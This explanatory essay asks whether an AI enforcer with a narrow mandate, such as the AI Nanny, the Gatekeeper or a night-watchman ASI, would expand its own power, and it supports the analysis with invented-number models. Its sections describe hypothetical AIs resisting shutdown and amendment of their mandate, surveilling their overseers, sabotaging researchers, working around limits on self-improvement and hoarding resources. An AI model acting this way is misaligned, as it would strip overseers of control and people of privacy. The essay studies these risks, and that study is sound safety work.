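# Would an AI enforcer with a narrow mandate expand its own power?

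## What an AI enforcer is and what its footprint means

Several writers on advanced AI have proposed giving one very capable system the narrow policing job of preventing a few kinds of catastrophe and leaving everything else to people. In the smallest version, designers build a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every task, and its only goal is to stop anyone from building another. It does not run the economy or settle disputes, and it is indifferent to how people live.

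Even this system has to know something about the world. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it watches the large computing centres where somebody could train a rival, and estimates a 2 percent chance that someone will evade it in the next decade. Reading AI researchers' correspondence would cut the chance to 1 percent. Owning the chip factories would cut it to half a percent, and a stock of weapons that nobody could match would reduce it slightly more. Nobody asked the system to acquire these extra powers, but its goal gives it no reason to avoid them. It matters whether a system with so small a task would keep acquiring them, because the smallness of the task is a large part of the case for trusting one system with it.

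An AI enforcer is an AI system whose only assigned goal is to prevent a short list of prohibited acts. Its mandate consists of those prohibitions and the powers its builders expressly give it to uphold them. A violator is anyone, human or AI, who attempts a prohibited act. The enforcer's footprint is the resources, surveillance and control over others that it holds or uses. Unused powers count because people who live under them still depend on the enforcer's restraint.

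An AI enforcer can have a large footprint without being highly intelligent. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin looks for the safest and simplest AI that could keep anyone from building a superintelligence, and arrives at a global surveillance state run by narrow AI, meaning software without general intelligence. This system would watch everyone despite being less capable than a superintelligence.

### Three proposals and what they grant

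In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) made an early and detailed proposal for an AI enforcer. He wanted to delay the Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, until people understood how to make it go well. His AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, perhaps by the margin that separates humans from apes. It would control a huge number of robots and be connected to powerful online and physical surveillance systems worldwide, as well as to robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation systems.

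Goertzel's Nanny has more goals than an enforcer would, including helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Its policing mandate is to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. What this mandate covers depends on what the Nanny needs, and it grows whenever somebody invents a new way around the Nanny. To limit the Nanny, Goertzel would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, against rapidly changing its own intelligence, and against any action whose result a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would also have to stay open to the suggestion that it was misreading its goals, and cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. The time limit is apparently not essential, since *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) also allows for a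 Nanny designed to forestall the Singularity forever.

The "Gatekeeper" in physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) is much closer to the one-item case. It is a superintelligence whose goal is to prevent the creation of another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. Its builders would install this goal so firmly that it survived recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself more capable. The Gatekeeper would watch for attempts to build a rival, using the least intrusive surveillance it could find, and respond in escalating steps. It might begin by spreading cultural ideas about the virtues of human self-determination. If researchers went ahead anyway, it would discourage them, then distract them, then sabotage their work, perhaps with nanotechnology that discreetly erased their progress from their computers and memories.

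Tegmark presents the Gatekeeper as one of twelve scenarios in the book, without recommending it. He notes that it would not step in to prevent great suffering or even human extinction, so long as nobody built a second superintelligence. In *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a summary of the twelve for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2017) writes that technological progress would be "forever stymied" under a Gatekeeper. Tegmark credits the idea to his colleague Anthony Aguirre. The website of *Keep the Future Human* now advertises an essay by Aguirre on why superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it".

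The Gatekeeper is a useful case because its goal already includes an instruction to stay small. But that instruction limits only how much it interferes, and a system can interfere very little while holding a great deal of power. A system that can edit a researcher's memory without anyone noticing has a very large footprint by the definition above, even if it rarely does so.

The most recent of the three proposals, Neyman's (2025) *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, imagines the United States and China racing towards artificial superintelligence (ASI) and agreeing to build one system jointly, or at least with each other's consent, to keep the peace. The name comes from the night-watchman state, which the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised. This is a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft and preserves its own monopoly on force. Neyman applies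 both functions to geopolitics. The night watchman would prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, and leave one-off murders to national police. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed, and if Russia went ahead, it would destroy the weapons without injuring people.

Neyman's night watchman would need to observe the world in enough detail to do its job, though Neyman wants the surveillance to be minimally intrusive. It would either stop training runs that might produce a competing ASI or audit the resulting systems, perhaps with extensive oversight of the training itself. It would prevent attempts to shut it down or alter its aims, except through procedures the parties had agreed on in advance. It would improve itself, or build stronger versions of itself, so that other countries could safely have stronger AI as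 well. Neyman takes no firm position on where the resources for this would come from, but suggests letting the system earn them by participating ethically in the world economy. Its other duties would include blocking premature claims to outer space and preventing extortion in negotiations between states.

Neyman also suggests ways to divide the power. Separate systems could handle biological threats and unsafe AI, or an American and a Chinese night watchman could oversee each other. The work could also be split so that one system decides on an action, another checks that it falls within the mandate, and a third carries it out. In a weaker version, the night watchman would rely on diplomacy because countries had refused to hand over the means of force. All of these options change who holds the footprint, but only the diplomatic version clearly makes it smaller.

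The proposals differ most sharply on self-improvement. Goertzel would inhibit it, and *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) defines an AI Nanny partly by its absence. Tegmark assumes that self-improvement is how the Gatekeeper becomes superintelligent. Neyman makes it a duty, which is reasonable because a night watchman that never improved would have to hold everyone else's AI below a fixed ceiling for as long as it lasted. But it also means the system's own capability has no fixed limit. Neyman expects the system to keep the peace fairly easily because it will be by far the most capable AI and will make sure it stays so. How much capability that takes depends on what everyone else can build.

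So a short mandate doesn't guarantee an enforcer with a small footprint. The Gatekeeper has the shortest goal of the three, but its powers are as frightening as any in the other two. Goertzel's long list contains most of the explicit restraints.

### Where a large footprint comes from

An enforcer could end up with a large footprint for three quite different reasons, and the proposals run them together.

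Sometimes the builders wrote the power into the mandate, as with Goertzel's robots and the night watchman's authority to resist an unauthorised shutdown. These provisions are not evidence that a narrow goal leads to expansion, because people chose to include them.

In other cases the enforcer can't do its task without the power. Turchin and colleagues considered what human institutions would need to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI. A United Nations agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear programmes would need much tighter and faster controls than that agency has. It would need authority to use force, possibly including cyber weapons and even nuclear ones, and they conclude that it would amount to a world government built only to contain AI. They also listed scarce things such a body might control: chip factories (about 200 in the world when they wrote), supercomputers and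 large data centres (thousands), electricity, internet access, programmers, and knowledge of how to build AI. Chip factories are the easiest to watch because there are so few of them. But closing them might come too late, because existing computers may be enough to build the forbidden system, and then the enforcer would have to control data centres as well. Turchin and colleagues thought that home computers off the network were probably too weak to matter. If methods improved until they did matter, the unavoidable part of the footprint would extend to private homes.

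The analysis concerns human enforcers, and an AI system might manage with less force or with better-aimed inspections. Still, it suggests that an AI enforcer could be more intrusive than any existing government even if it had no tendency to expand and took only the power its job required.

Finally, the enforcer might seek a power that the task does not strictly need, to reduce the chance of failure a little further. The chip factories and weapons in the opening example are meant to be powers of this sort. The dispute about narrow mandates is really about these powers. Before anyone switches the system on, drafters can remove a provision from the mandate, and governments can decide that a task is not worth the powers it requires. But the enforcer itself would decide whether to take one more precaution, after it is running and perhaps many times.

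Whether a power is necessary or extra depends on how much risk of failure the mandate allows. If the chance of a rival superintelligence must stay at or below 1 percent per decade, then in the opening example watching the computing centres is too little, reading the researchers' correspondence is necessary, and owning the chip factories is extra. If the limit is half a percent, the factories become necessary too. If the mandate is only to "prevent" a rival, with no figure, then no power is clearly extra, since any remaining risk can count as part of the task still undone. Tegmark's "as little as necessary" and Neyman's "enough detail" both leave the figure open, so either phrase can be read as a real restraint or as none, depending on the figure the enforcer chooses.

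### Having a reason to gain power, and acting on it

The argument that an enforcer would take the extra precautions rests on the distinction between final and instrumental goals, and does not assume that the enforcer enjoys power. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to a final one. A traveller, for example, wants a train ticket only in order to ride the train. An AI enforcer's final goal is that no prohibited act occurs, and it could want cameras, money and chip factories only as means to that goal.

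This is why one of Goertzel's replies to his critics, sound as far as it goes, leaves the main worry standing. Goertzel argues that the corrupting effect of power is a fact about human psychology, and that a system designed to pursue certain goals has no reason to swap them for the goal of becoming a dictator. That may well be right. But an enforcer whose goals never changed could still want more power, as a way of reaching the goals it began with. (Goertzel has a separate reply to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that AI systems in general would seek resources; it turns on the Nanny's having no equals to compete with.)

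Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as survival, resources and information. Tegmark writes that almost regardless of what an advanced form of life is trying to maximize, it will need resources, so it has an incentive to push its technology to the limit and then expand. His examples of what it might maximize are intelligence, longevity, knowledge and interesting experiences, and there is always more of these to have. Prevention is a different sort of goal, because the best possible result is that the event never happens, and the probability of that cannot exceed 1. The two sides disagree about whether this ceiling would ever lead an enforcer to stop, or whether it would use resources without limit to get closer to it.

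The answer depends partly on how the enforcer chooses. A maximizer is an agent that picks the option with the highest expected score on its goal. Give an enforcer of this type a score of 1 if no violation occurs and 0 if one does. Its expected score for an option *a* is then

1 × P(no violation | *a*) + 0 × P(violation | *a*) = 1 − P(violation | *a*),

where P(violation | *a*) is the probability that a violation occurs if the enforcer takes that option. The footprint appears nowhere in the formula. It can affect the choice only by changing the probability, so an option with a 99.99 percent chance of success beats one with 99.9 percent, even if the difference comes from a camera in every bedroom. Goertzel's Nanny comes close to this design, since he has it choose the actions that it calculates will best help it achieve its goals. His inhibitions are among those goals, however, and would enter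 the score as well. How the Nanny behaved would depend on the weight of each inhibition against the rest, and his sketch does not give the weights.

An agent is under instrumental pressure when its goal gives it a reason to gain more power, but it may not act on that reason. Gaining the power may hinder the agent's goal more than it helps, for instance if seizing the chip factories would drive several governments into a secret programme of their own. The agent may also have another goal that matters more to it, or it may settle for an option that is good enough instead of maximizing. Greater capability is useful for almost any goal, which seems to give every AI system a reason to improve itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that a system able to do so would also have reason to fear more capable systems, including those produced by its own self-improvement, much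 as humans have reason to fear the AI they build, and that it would therefore probably hold back. If he is right, the fear applies with some force to Neyman's night watchman, which has a duty to build stronger versions of itself and would fail at everything else if one of them did not share its mandate.

Some argue that an enforcer that cares only about preventing violations will nearly always find another precaution worth taking, so its footprint will grow until something stops it. Critics answer that this conclusion depends on assumptions about how the system weighs drawbacks and chooses among options, and that a narrow goal does not imply those assumptions. Other researchers take this risk seriously and try to build systems that would avoid such growth, by making them optimize less hard, by limiting their task and side effects, or by having them accept correction and shutdown.

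## The case that an enforcer would keep expanding

The best-known argument that an AI system would seek power whatever its goal starts with a chess robot. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) claimed that, without special precautions, a robot whose only goal was to play chess would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. He simplified the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). A robot that wants to play good chess should try to stay on, because it cannot play once it is off. Omohundro thinks the same reasoning holds for almost any simple goal. It certainly seems to hold for an enforcer, which cannot prevent a war or a pandemic once it is off.

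Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. He finds drives in committees, companies and bacteria too. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12*, objects that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, when being smart and wanting something are separate matters. Omohundro can accept this distinction because his argument doesn't assume that the robot wants to dominate.

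The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named instrumental convergence, finds the word "drive" unhelpful. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) observes that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, but filing one makes sense for people with all sorts of aims because it prevents trouble that would interfere with those aims. His list of convergent means is close to Omohundro's: survival, unchanged final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

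### The drives of an enforcer

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro argues that a system protecting itself would do more than guard its off switch. It would harden its hardware, store its data redundantly, and learn to detect deception. It would also spread itself over many sites, because damage is usually local, and make copies of itself or build other agents to act for it. Though absurd in a chess robot, all this looks like competent engineering in an enforcer. A government commissioning one might well ask for most of it, since a violator's obvious first move is to disable the enforcer. The resulting police system would run in too many places for anyone to switch off.

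A change to the mandate threatens the goal in much the same way. Omohundro's robot resists a programmer who wants it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Suppose that after fifty years the countries behind Neyman's night watchman decide they know how to build other superintelligences safely, and vote to lift the ban on building them. At the time of the vote, the system's goal still includes preventing other superintelligences, and the amendment would make them more likely, so the system has a reason to delay or sway the vote. Neyman's exception for procedures agreed in advance would cover this case, but only if the exception is part of the system's own goal and not just a clause in the treaty.

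Omohundro allows that a system would want to change its goals in a few cases. In one, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, a system in a conflict might give itself a desire for retribution, even retribution that would badly harm the system itself, and then show this desire to its opponents so that they believe its threats. An enforcer that works by deterrence could have the same reason to make itself more vengeful than its builders intended.

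More resources help with nearly every goal, and Omohundro adds that a system would want them early, both to use them for longer and to keep others from using them. Keeping resources from others matters much more to an enforcer than to a chess program, because it is central to enforcement. Acquiring a supercomputer lowers the risk both by adding to the enforcer's capacity and by preventing violators from using that machine.

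An enforcer would also have a reason to keep gathering information. Bostrom notes that in formal models information never has negative value, and has zero value only if it could not affect any decision. A chess robot can therefore ignore most facts about the world, but an enforcer has to find people who are hiding, and it can rule out very little in advance. An electricity bill, a resignation or a purchase of laboratory glassware might be the clue to a secret project. The enforcer therefore has a reason to read everyone's correspondence, including that of people it has no grounds to suspect.

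The drive towards efficiency could let an enforcer give the same protection with fewer computers, but a maximizer would use the savings for further protection. Omohundro says such a system shifts resources among its parts until the last unit given to each does equal good. An enforcer would therefore move effort between cameras, factory inspections and weapons until no further shift improved protection. This rule determines how the enforcer divides its resources but doesn't limit the total.

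Goertzel hoped to inhibit self-improvement in his Nanny. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro calls such efforts hopeless. He argues that if changing its own code would serve a system's goals, the system will treat any barrier as a problem to solve. Even a system that felt something like nausea at altering its code could build a separate agent to do the improved computation, or write a new layer of software on top of the old one and improve that. This argument is persuasive if the inhibition is separate from the system's goals, but less so if the goals themselves count such workarounds as failures. The designers would then have to describe the workarounds well enough to cover ones they had not thought of.

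All of this assumes that the enforcer is a maximizer or something close to one. Omohundro expects powerful systems to become so, because others can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and end up with less fuel. Bostrom is more cautious. An agent that does not expect to meet clever exploiters, he points out, may do better to leave some inconsistencies alone and save itself the effort of removing them. An enforcer is badly placed to use that excuse, since it has opponents looking for weaknesses. (Formal theorems on power-seeking have since tested how much follows from consistent preferences alone.)

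### Why a prohibition is harder to finish than a task

Most of the literature's examples are production tasks, and Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI may keep expanding even when such a task is finite. He discusses this under infrastructure profusion, his term for an AI that turns more and more of the world into equipment for serving its goal. An AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth, and then much of the observable universe, into paperclips. If the goal is one million paperclips instead, Bostrom writes that a reasonable AI still "never assigns exactly zero probability to it having failed to achieve its goal", since it may have miscounted. Counting again therefore has a slightly higher expected value than halting, and so does counting a third time. In the 2012 paper the goal is only 32 paperclips, and the agent still runs test after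 test and gathers more resources to run them.

This looks like the weakest part of the case because its example is a machine that recounts paperclips forever. The argument about an enforcer doesn't depend on such odd behavior. The machine's doubt is about something that has already happened, and each recount reduces it. An enforcer has some doubts of that kind too, since somebody may have secretly finished a rival superintelligence last year. But most of its uncertainty is about what people might do in the future, and that would remain even if it knew for certain that nobody had broken the prohibition so far.

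In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI will want all the resources it can get if even one of its goals is impossible to satisfy fully, can never be known for certain to have been achieved, or requires defending something until the end of time. They mostly have in mind AIs with many messy goals, at least one of which is likely to meet one of these conditions. But they extend the argument to an AI that wants only to paint a particular car red. It could probably still spend energy on making extra sure that the car was red, and on defences against anyone who might paint it blue. Enforcing a prohibition with no end date is almost entirely defence, so an enforcer would have this reason to seek more resources from its first day.

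The enforcer would also have far more to guard than a car. A ban on building a rival superintelligence applies in every country and every basement, and later perhaps on other planets. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence that cared only about what happened in one small volume of space, such as its home planet, would have reason to harvest the resources of the cosmos. It could use them to build computers that worked out better ways of using the small region, and to build ever stronger defences around it. Restricting the mandate to Earth would therefore not keep the enforcer there if it were a maximizer and could leave using few resources.

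Enforcing a ban differs from making paperclips because people will hide from the enforcer, lie to it and look for gaps. Yudkowsky and Soares say, as one danger among several, that an AI with all the resources it wanted might still see humans as a source of threats, because they could build a rival superintelligence. Preventing that act is the whole goal of Tegmark's Gatekeeper, and anyone with the relevant skills is a possible violator. Because the Gatekeeper must never allow the act even once, it can't rely on punishing people afterwards, as ordinary police do. It has to act against people who are able to break the ban or are suspected of trying, which means controlling many who would never have broken it. Violators may also grow stronger over time, but the argument does not depend on that.

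Finally, removing the enforcer makes every later violation easier, whereas switching off a chess robot only prevents some games of chess. For an enforcer whose only goal is to prevent prohibited acts, a parliament that lawfully votes to retire it is much like a terrorist who bombs its data centres, because both make a prohibited act more likely. The enforcer would have reason to watch its overseers at least as closely as anyone else, since they are best placed to remove it.

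### A model with invented numbers

A small model helps to show what would set the size of the footprint. All of its numbers are invented. Let r be the enforcer's resources in arbitrary units, and suppose that the chance of a violation in any one year is

p(r) = 0.10 × 2^(−r).

With no resources, the chance p is 10 percent, and each extra unit halves it. Ten units bring it down to about 0.01 percent. The gains shrink quickly, but p never reaches zero, so an enforcer that cares only about lowering p always does better with one more unit.

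Now suppose that resources also count against the enforcer by the standard of its own goal. Each unit costs c per year, on a scale where a violation costs 1. The enforcer then minimizes

0.10 × 2^(−r) + c × r.

It should stop at the point where a little more r would reduce the first term by exactly as much as it added to the second. The first term falls at a rate of 0.10 × ln 2 × 2^(−r), which is 0.0693 × 2^(−r). Setting that equal to c gives

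r = log₂(0.0693 / c).

If c is 0.001, the enforcer stops at about 6.1 units. If c is 0.0001, it stops at about 9.4. (If c is above 0.0693, it takes nothing at all.)

Builders might instead set a tolerable risk for the whole mandate. If resources stay constant and the yearly chance of a violation is p, the chance of at least one violation in T years is 1 − (1 − p)^T. Keeping that at 1 percent takes 3.3 units of resources for a one-year mandate and 13.3 for a thousand-year one, because the longer mandate requires a yearly chance about a thousand times smaller.

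| What the enforcer aims for | Resources (r) | Yearly chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible chance, resources cost nothing | no limit | falls towards zero |
| Lowest sum of risk and cost, c = 0.001 | 6.1 | 0.14% |
| Lowest sum of risk and cost, c = 0.0001 | 9.4 | 0.014% |
| 1% total risk over one year | 3.3 | 1% |
| 1% total risk over 1,000 years | 13.3 | 0.001% |

If the mandate has no end date, no fixed amount of resources is enough, because any constant, nonzero yearly chance of a violation makes one almost certain in the long run. The enforcer would have to keep adding resources, although in this model it could do so slowly. A schedule that starts at 4.3 units and reaches 24.3 in the thousandth year would keep the chance of a violation ever occurring below 1 percent.

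The number of prohibitions on the list matters much less. Suppose the builders add a second prohibited act, just as likely as the first, and the same resources guard against both. That doubles the 0.10 and raises the stopping point by one unit. If the second act needs its own equipment, the footprint might double. In both cases, only the cost term or a risk limit over a fixed period makes the enforcer stop expanding. Limiting the list to one item does not.

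The result depends on the shape of the curve. If each halving of the risk took twice as much hardware instead of one more unit, the thousand-year mandate would need about a thousand times the hardware of the one-year mandate, rather than four times as many units. The model also assumes that more resources never increase the risk and that the violators don't change. But it reproduces one of Bostrom's less obvious claims. He expects the cost of resources in space to fall radically as technology matures, since one successful self-reproducing probe could start a self-sustaining colonization, so he thinks the building of safeguards might continue indefinitely despite steeply declining returns. In the model, every tenfold fall in c adds 3.3 units to the stopping point, which rises without limit as c approaches zero.

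### When the next precaution gains almost nothing

People do not keep adding protection to remove ever smaller risks. A shopkeeper buys a second lock and perhaps an alarm, but stops long before a twentieth lock, even though it would make a burglary very slightly less likely. With 20 units of resources, the enforcer in the model faces a yearly risk of about one in ten million. It seems bizarre that it would seize more to halve that risk.

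But the shopkeeper stops because she has other uses for the money, such as stock or a holiday, that matter far more to her than a twentieth lock. An enforcer whose only goal is a prohibition has no other goal to weigh against a precaution, so even the tiny gain from halving a risk of one in ten million is enough reason to act. The precautions do compete with one another, since a computer that is busy reading mail cannot also simulate pandemics, but this only determines which precaution comes first. In his note on the 32 paperclips, Bostrom says the agent keeps testing so long as using the resources involves no relevant loss and no other action has a higher expected utility.

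Making the enforcer care less about the distant future would not necessarily stop it from expanding. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts later resources at a steady rate and can expand no faster than light. He argues that discounting would not eventually make further expansion not worthwhile, because it shrinks by the same factor the present value of the resources a later expedition would use and of those it would gain.

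He accepts other limits. An agent without easy ways to acquire resources may find that expansion isn't worth the effort, and a latecomer may find that equally powerful rivals already hold everything within reach. Even an agent with no rivals might avoid inventing a technology that could threaten its stability, much as a world government might avoid developing tools that would help rebels. An enforcer would have similar reasons to avoid conspicuous seizures that provoked resistance. These limits would probably affect how it expanded more than how much. A maximizer that expected a fight over the chip factories could turn first to quiet surveillance, or to resources that nobody was using.

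So the builders would have to give the enforcer a second goal. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people's desire for oxygen is easy to satisfy and their desire to improve the world is not, and that the two together are still impossible to satisfy. A second goal restrains the enforcer only if expansion itself damages that goal. If the enforcer also wants a certain cathedral to stay standing, then once the cathedral is safe, the prohibition alone again determines what it does. If it wants people to live unwatched, every camera works against that goal, so the model's c is above zero for cameras, though it would still be zero for a computer on an asteroid. Tegmark's instruction to interfere as little as necessary would not discourage building that computer either.

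Giving the enforcer what it wants so that it won't seek more power looks even harder. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers could reduce the danger from some AIs by giving them things they want that are easy to provide, such as a promise not to retire them. It warns that this would stop working once AIs were vastly more powerful than humanity. Even before then, an enforcer wouldn't be a suitable candidate, because it wants nobody ever to commit a certain act, and no developer can guarantee that.

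The strongest proponents doubt that designers could build in the missing restraint. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a planner works more simply and stably by pushing the world in some direction than by pushing only a little and building nothing else that pushes harder. They present this as a recurring lesson of research so far, and say their analogies simplify a reason that is harder to convey. Their claim is an expert judgement about what designers will find difficult, and it is weaker than the argument about pure prohibitions, which follows once one grants a maximizer for which more resources always help and have no downside. Bostrom allows for exceptions, since his paperclip maker has no reason to stop unless its motivation is "of a special kind" or its goal also penalizes plans that affect too much of the world.

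## The case that expansion does not follow from the goal

One complaint Goertzel heard about his AI Nanny was that Omohundro had already proved that any AI system would seek resources and power. Goertzel admired Omohundro's paper but replied that its arguments were "mainly evolutionary". He wrote that they apply to an AI that must compete for survival with systems about as intelligent and powerful as itself. The Nanny would have no such competitors. It would be smarter and more powerful than any human, and one of its goals would be to keep things that way for 200 years.

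An AI system could plausibly lose its drive for power if it had no rivals. Birds on islands without predators often lose the ability to fly, and a company without competitors can let its costs rise. If AI systems sought power only because rivals forced them to, an enforcer that nobody could challenge would be the safest kind.

### Whether the pressure comes from rivals

In his 2008 talk, Omohundro uses evolution to explain how agents come to have consistent preferences. Competing firms and species exploit each other's irrational habits and so push each other towards consistency, he says, but this pressure reaches only the weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting. A self-improving AI would look for every weakness in itself and remove those that didn't take too much effort to fix. His argument about resources doesn't depend on rivals. More resources help with almost any goal, so the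 chess robot would try to get a second computer even if it were the only machine on Earth.

Having no rivals removes some reasons for gaining power. Bostrom notes that a singleton, meaning an agent with no serious rivals that can set policy for the whole world, would have no arms races to win. But he argues that extra resources would still be useful, for example for backup systems and stronger defences. He therefore rejects an argument close to Goertzel's, which holds that because people accumulate wealth partly for status, mates and influence, a superintelligence that didn't compete for these things would acquire only the computers it needed to run its own mind. Bostrom calls this conclusion "entirely unwarranted".

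Dominance may even strengthen the worry that an enforcer would expand its power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses decision theory to analyse instrumental convergence and finds at least some truth in it. He doubts that it predicts much in general, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. But he thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, and a dominant enforcer would be such an agent.

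Goertzel's reply also has an exception. He says it fails if someone gets past the Nanny's defences and builds an AI that can compete with it, or if the Nanny meets alien minds. Tegmark's Gatekeeper exists only to prevent anyone from building such an AI. Even if the Gatekeeper has no rival now, one that might exist next year gives it a reason to gain power today.

### From useful power to power-seeking

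A better objection grants that power would be useful and asks why an agent would therefore seek it. Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence infers the seeking from the usefulness. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
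- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad argues that Goal Realization does not establish the other two claims, because agents have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. How far agents pursue something also matters. Most people want a salary, but few would rob a bank for more money, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Most people would probably fail if they tried, but Thorstad thinks they also find the idea unappealing.

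This argument is persuasive about people, and perhaps about AI systems with many goals. It is much less persuasive about an enforcer whose only goal is a prohibition, because no concern for fairness or the rule of law would hold it back. Thorstad says that misalignment would lead to catastrophe only if it were drastic, for example if an AI gave far too little weight to people's loss of control. He doubts that developers would produce such a system by accident. But a pure enforcer gives that loss no weight, because its builders left everything except the prohibited acts out of its goal.

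The worry about footprint also does not depend on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is a stronger claim. An enforcer could expand well beyond what its task needed without disempowering humanity. For example, it could read everyone's letters for a century and still leave people in charge of their governments.

Thorstad also questions whether anyone would end up with so single-minded a machine. He discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs. Thorstad thinks such stories assume a machine that takes its goals as simple formulas and has only a primitive understanding of what people mean. Language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, understand instructions much better. Such a model would presumably not take "prevent engineered pandemics"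 to mean confining everyone to their homes forever.

To illustrate this, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting all humans with tumours, it answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering without causing unnecessary harm.

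This exchange shows very little. It was one conversation with one model, which had no laboratory or patients, so its answer did not commit it to any action. The model recognised a monstrous plan that Thorstad's question had described for it, but we cannot infer from this how it would choose among its own plans over months of work. Thorstad grants that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to say so. GPT-4o also did not have the sole aim he asked it to imagine, since OpenAI had trained it to avoid causing harm as well. That partly supports him, because it suggests that developers tend to build systems with more than one concern, but it means GPT-4o's answer is not evidence of how a system with a single aim would behave.

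The tumour question is also too easy. An enforcer would more often face choices on which sensible people disagree, such as whether to keep phone records for another year. Understanding what its builders meant would not help much if they had never decided how much risk to tolerate.

Training could also leave an enforcer with a taste for power that its builders never intended. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys, and which then collected keys and ignored the chests. An enforcer that trained on exercises in which more cameras always caught more violators might likewise come to value cameras for their own sake. Thorstad answers that many such failures come from very simple systems, that broad training makes them rarer, and that no known case comes close to the degree he thinks a catastrophe would require. (He also criticises the formal theorems on power-seeking.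 Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, runs a formal test of his own and finds that even agents with randomly selected desires would lean towards certain kinds of choice.)

### When taking more power would be rational

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the danger of AI takeover more seriously than Thorstad does, but he agrees that the usefulness of power is not enough to make an AI seek it. His *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) sets out the conditions under which an AI would rationally try to take over the world, which he says extend to milder forms of power-seeking. He sorts these conditions into agency, motivation and incentives. In a later essay, he admits that some of his earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague.

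The agency conditions require that the AI can search for plans and choose among them, that its behaviour comes from that process, and that it sticks to a plan long enough to carry it out. It must also consider plans that involve taking power. An enforcer that is good at its job would meet nearly all of these conditions, since it could not catch a patient violator without planning or recognise someone else's bid for power without knowing how one works. Even so, it might never consider taking power itself. Carlsmith would worry about relying on this if the AI would take power once it thought of doing so, because safety would then depend on a superintelligence continually making a mistake.

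An AI has a motive to seek power only if it cares about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough to gain the power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to break into extra computers. Carlsmith considers this a weak point in the classic arguments, since many useful tasks are short and he sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that care about the unlimited future. Enforcers are an exception because their builders want an outcome, the absence of violations, to last for decades or forever.

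The incentive conditions are much harder to meet. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who has a 50% chance of stealing $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, but would have to live on the run if she succeeded. Her choice depends on how happy she is in her job, how much she wants $10 million as a fugitive, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad failure would be, and how likely she is to succeed. An AI's other goals can also strongly affect its choice. Someone who wants to spend the week with their family and also make one paperclip would not leave home for a month of hacking just to be more certain of making the paperclip.

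A calculation with invented numbers shows how these factors might work for an enforcer. Suppose that its authorised powers give it a 99 percent chance of getting through the century without a violation. If it seizes the chip factories, the chance rises to 99.5 percent. If it tries and fails, governments dismantle much of it and the chance falls to 90 percent. Let g be what it gains by succeeding, l what it loses by failing, and p the probability of success. Seizing the factories is worthwhile only if

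p × g > (1 − p) × l, which means p > l / (g + l).

Here the gain g is 0.5 percentage points and the loss l is 9, so the enforcer needs about a 95 percent chance of success. If the factories would add only 0.1 points, it needs about 99 percent. An enforcer that is already doing well has little to gain and much to lose, so its goal gives it a reason to be cautious. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman 2010) makes a similar point about AIs that could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity. For them too, a lower chance of winning makes conflict less attractive than cooperation.

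Whether the enforcer would expand its power also depends on how it would have to do so. Carlsmith imagines someone who would gladly accept a flourishing kingdom but could get it only by bombing it to ruins. An enforcer whose mandate forbids large wars would be in a similar position if it could seize the factories only by starting one.

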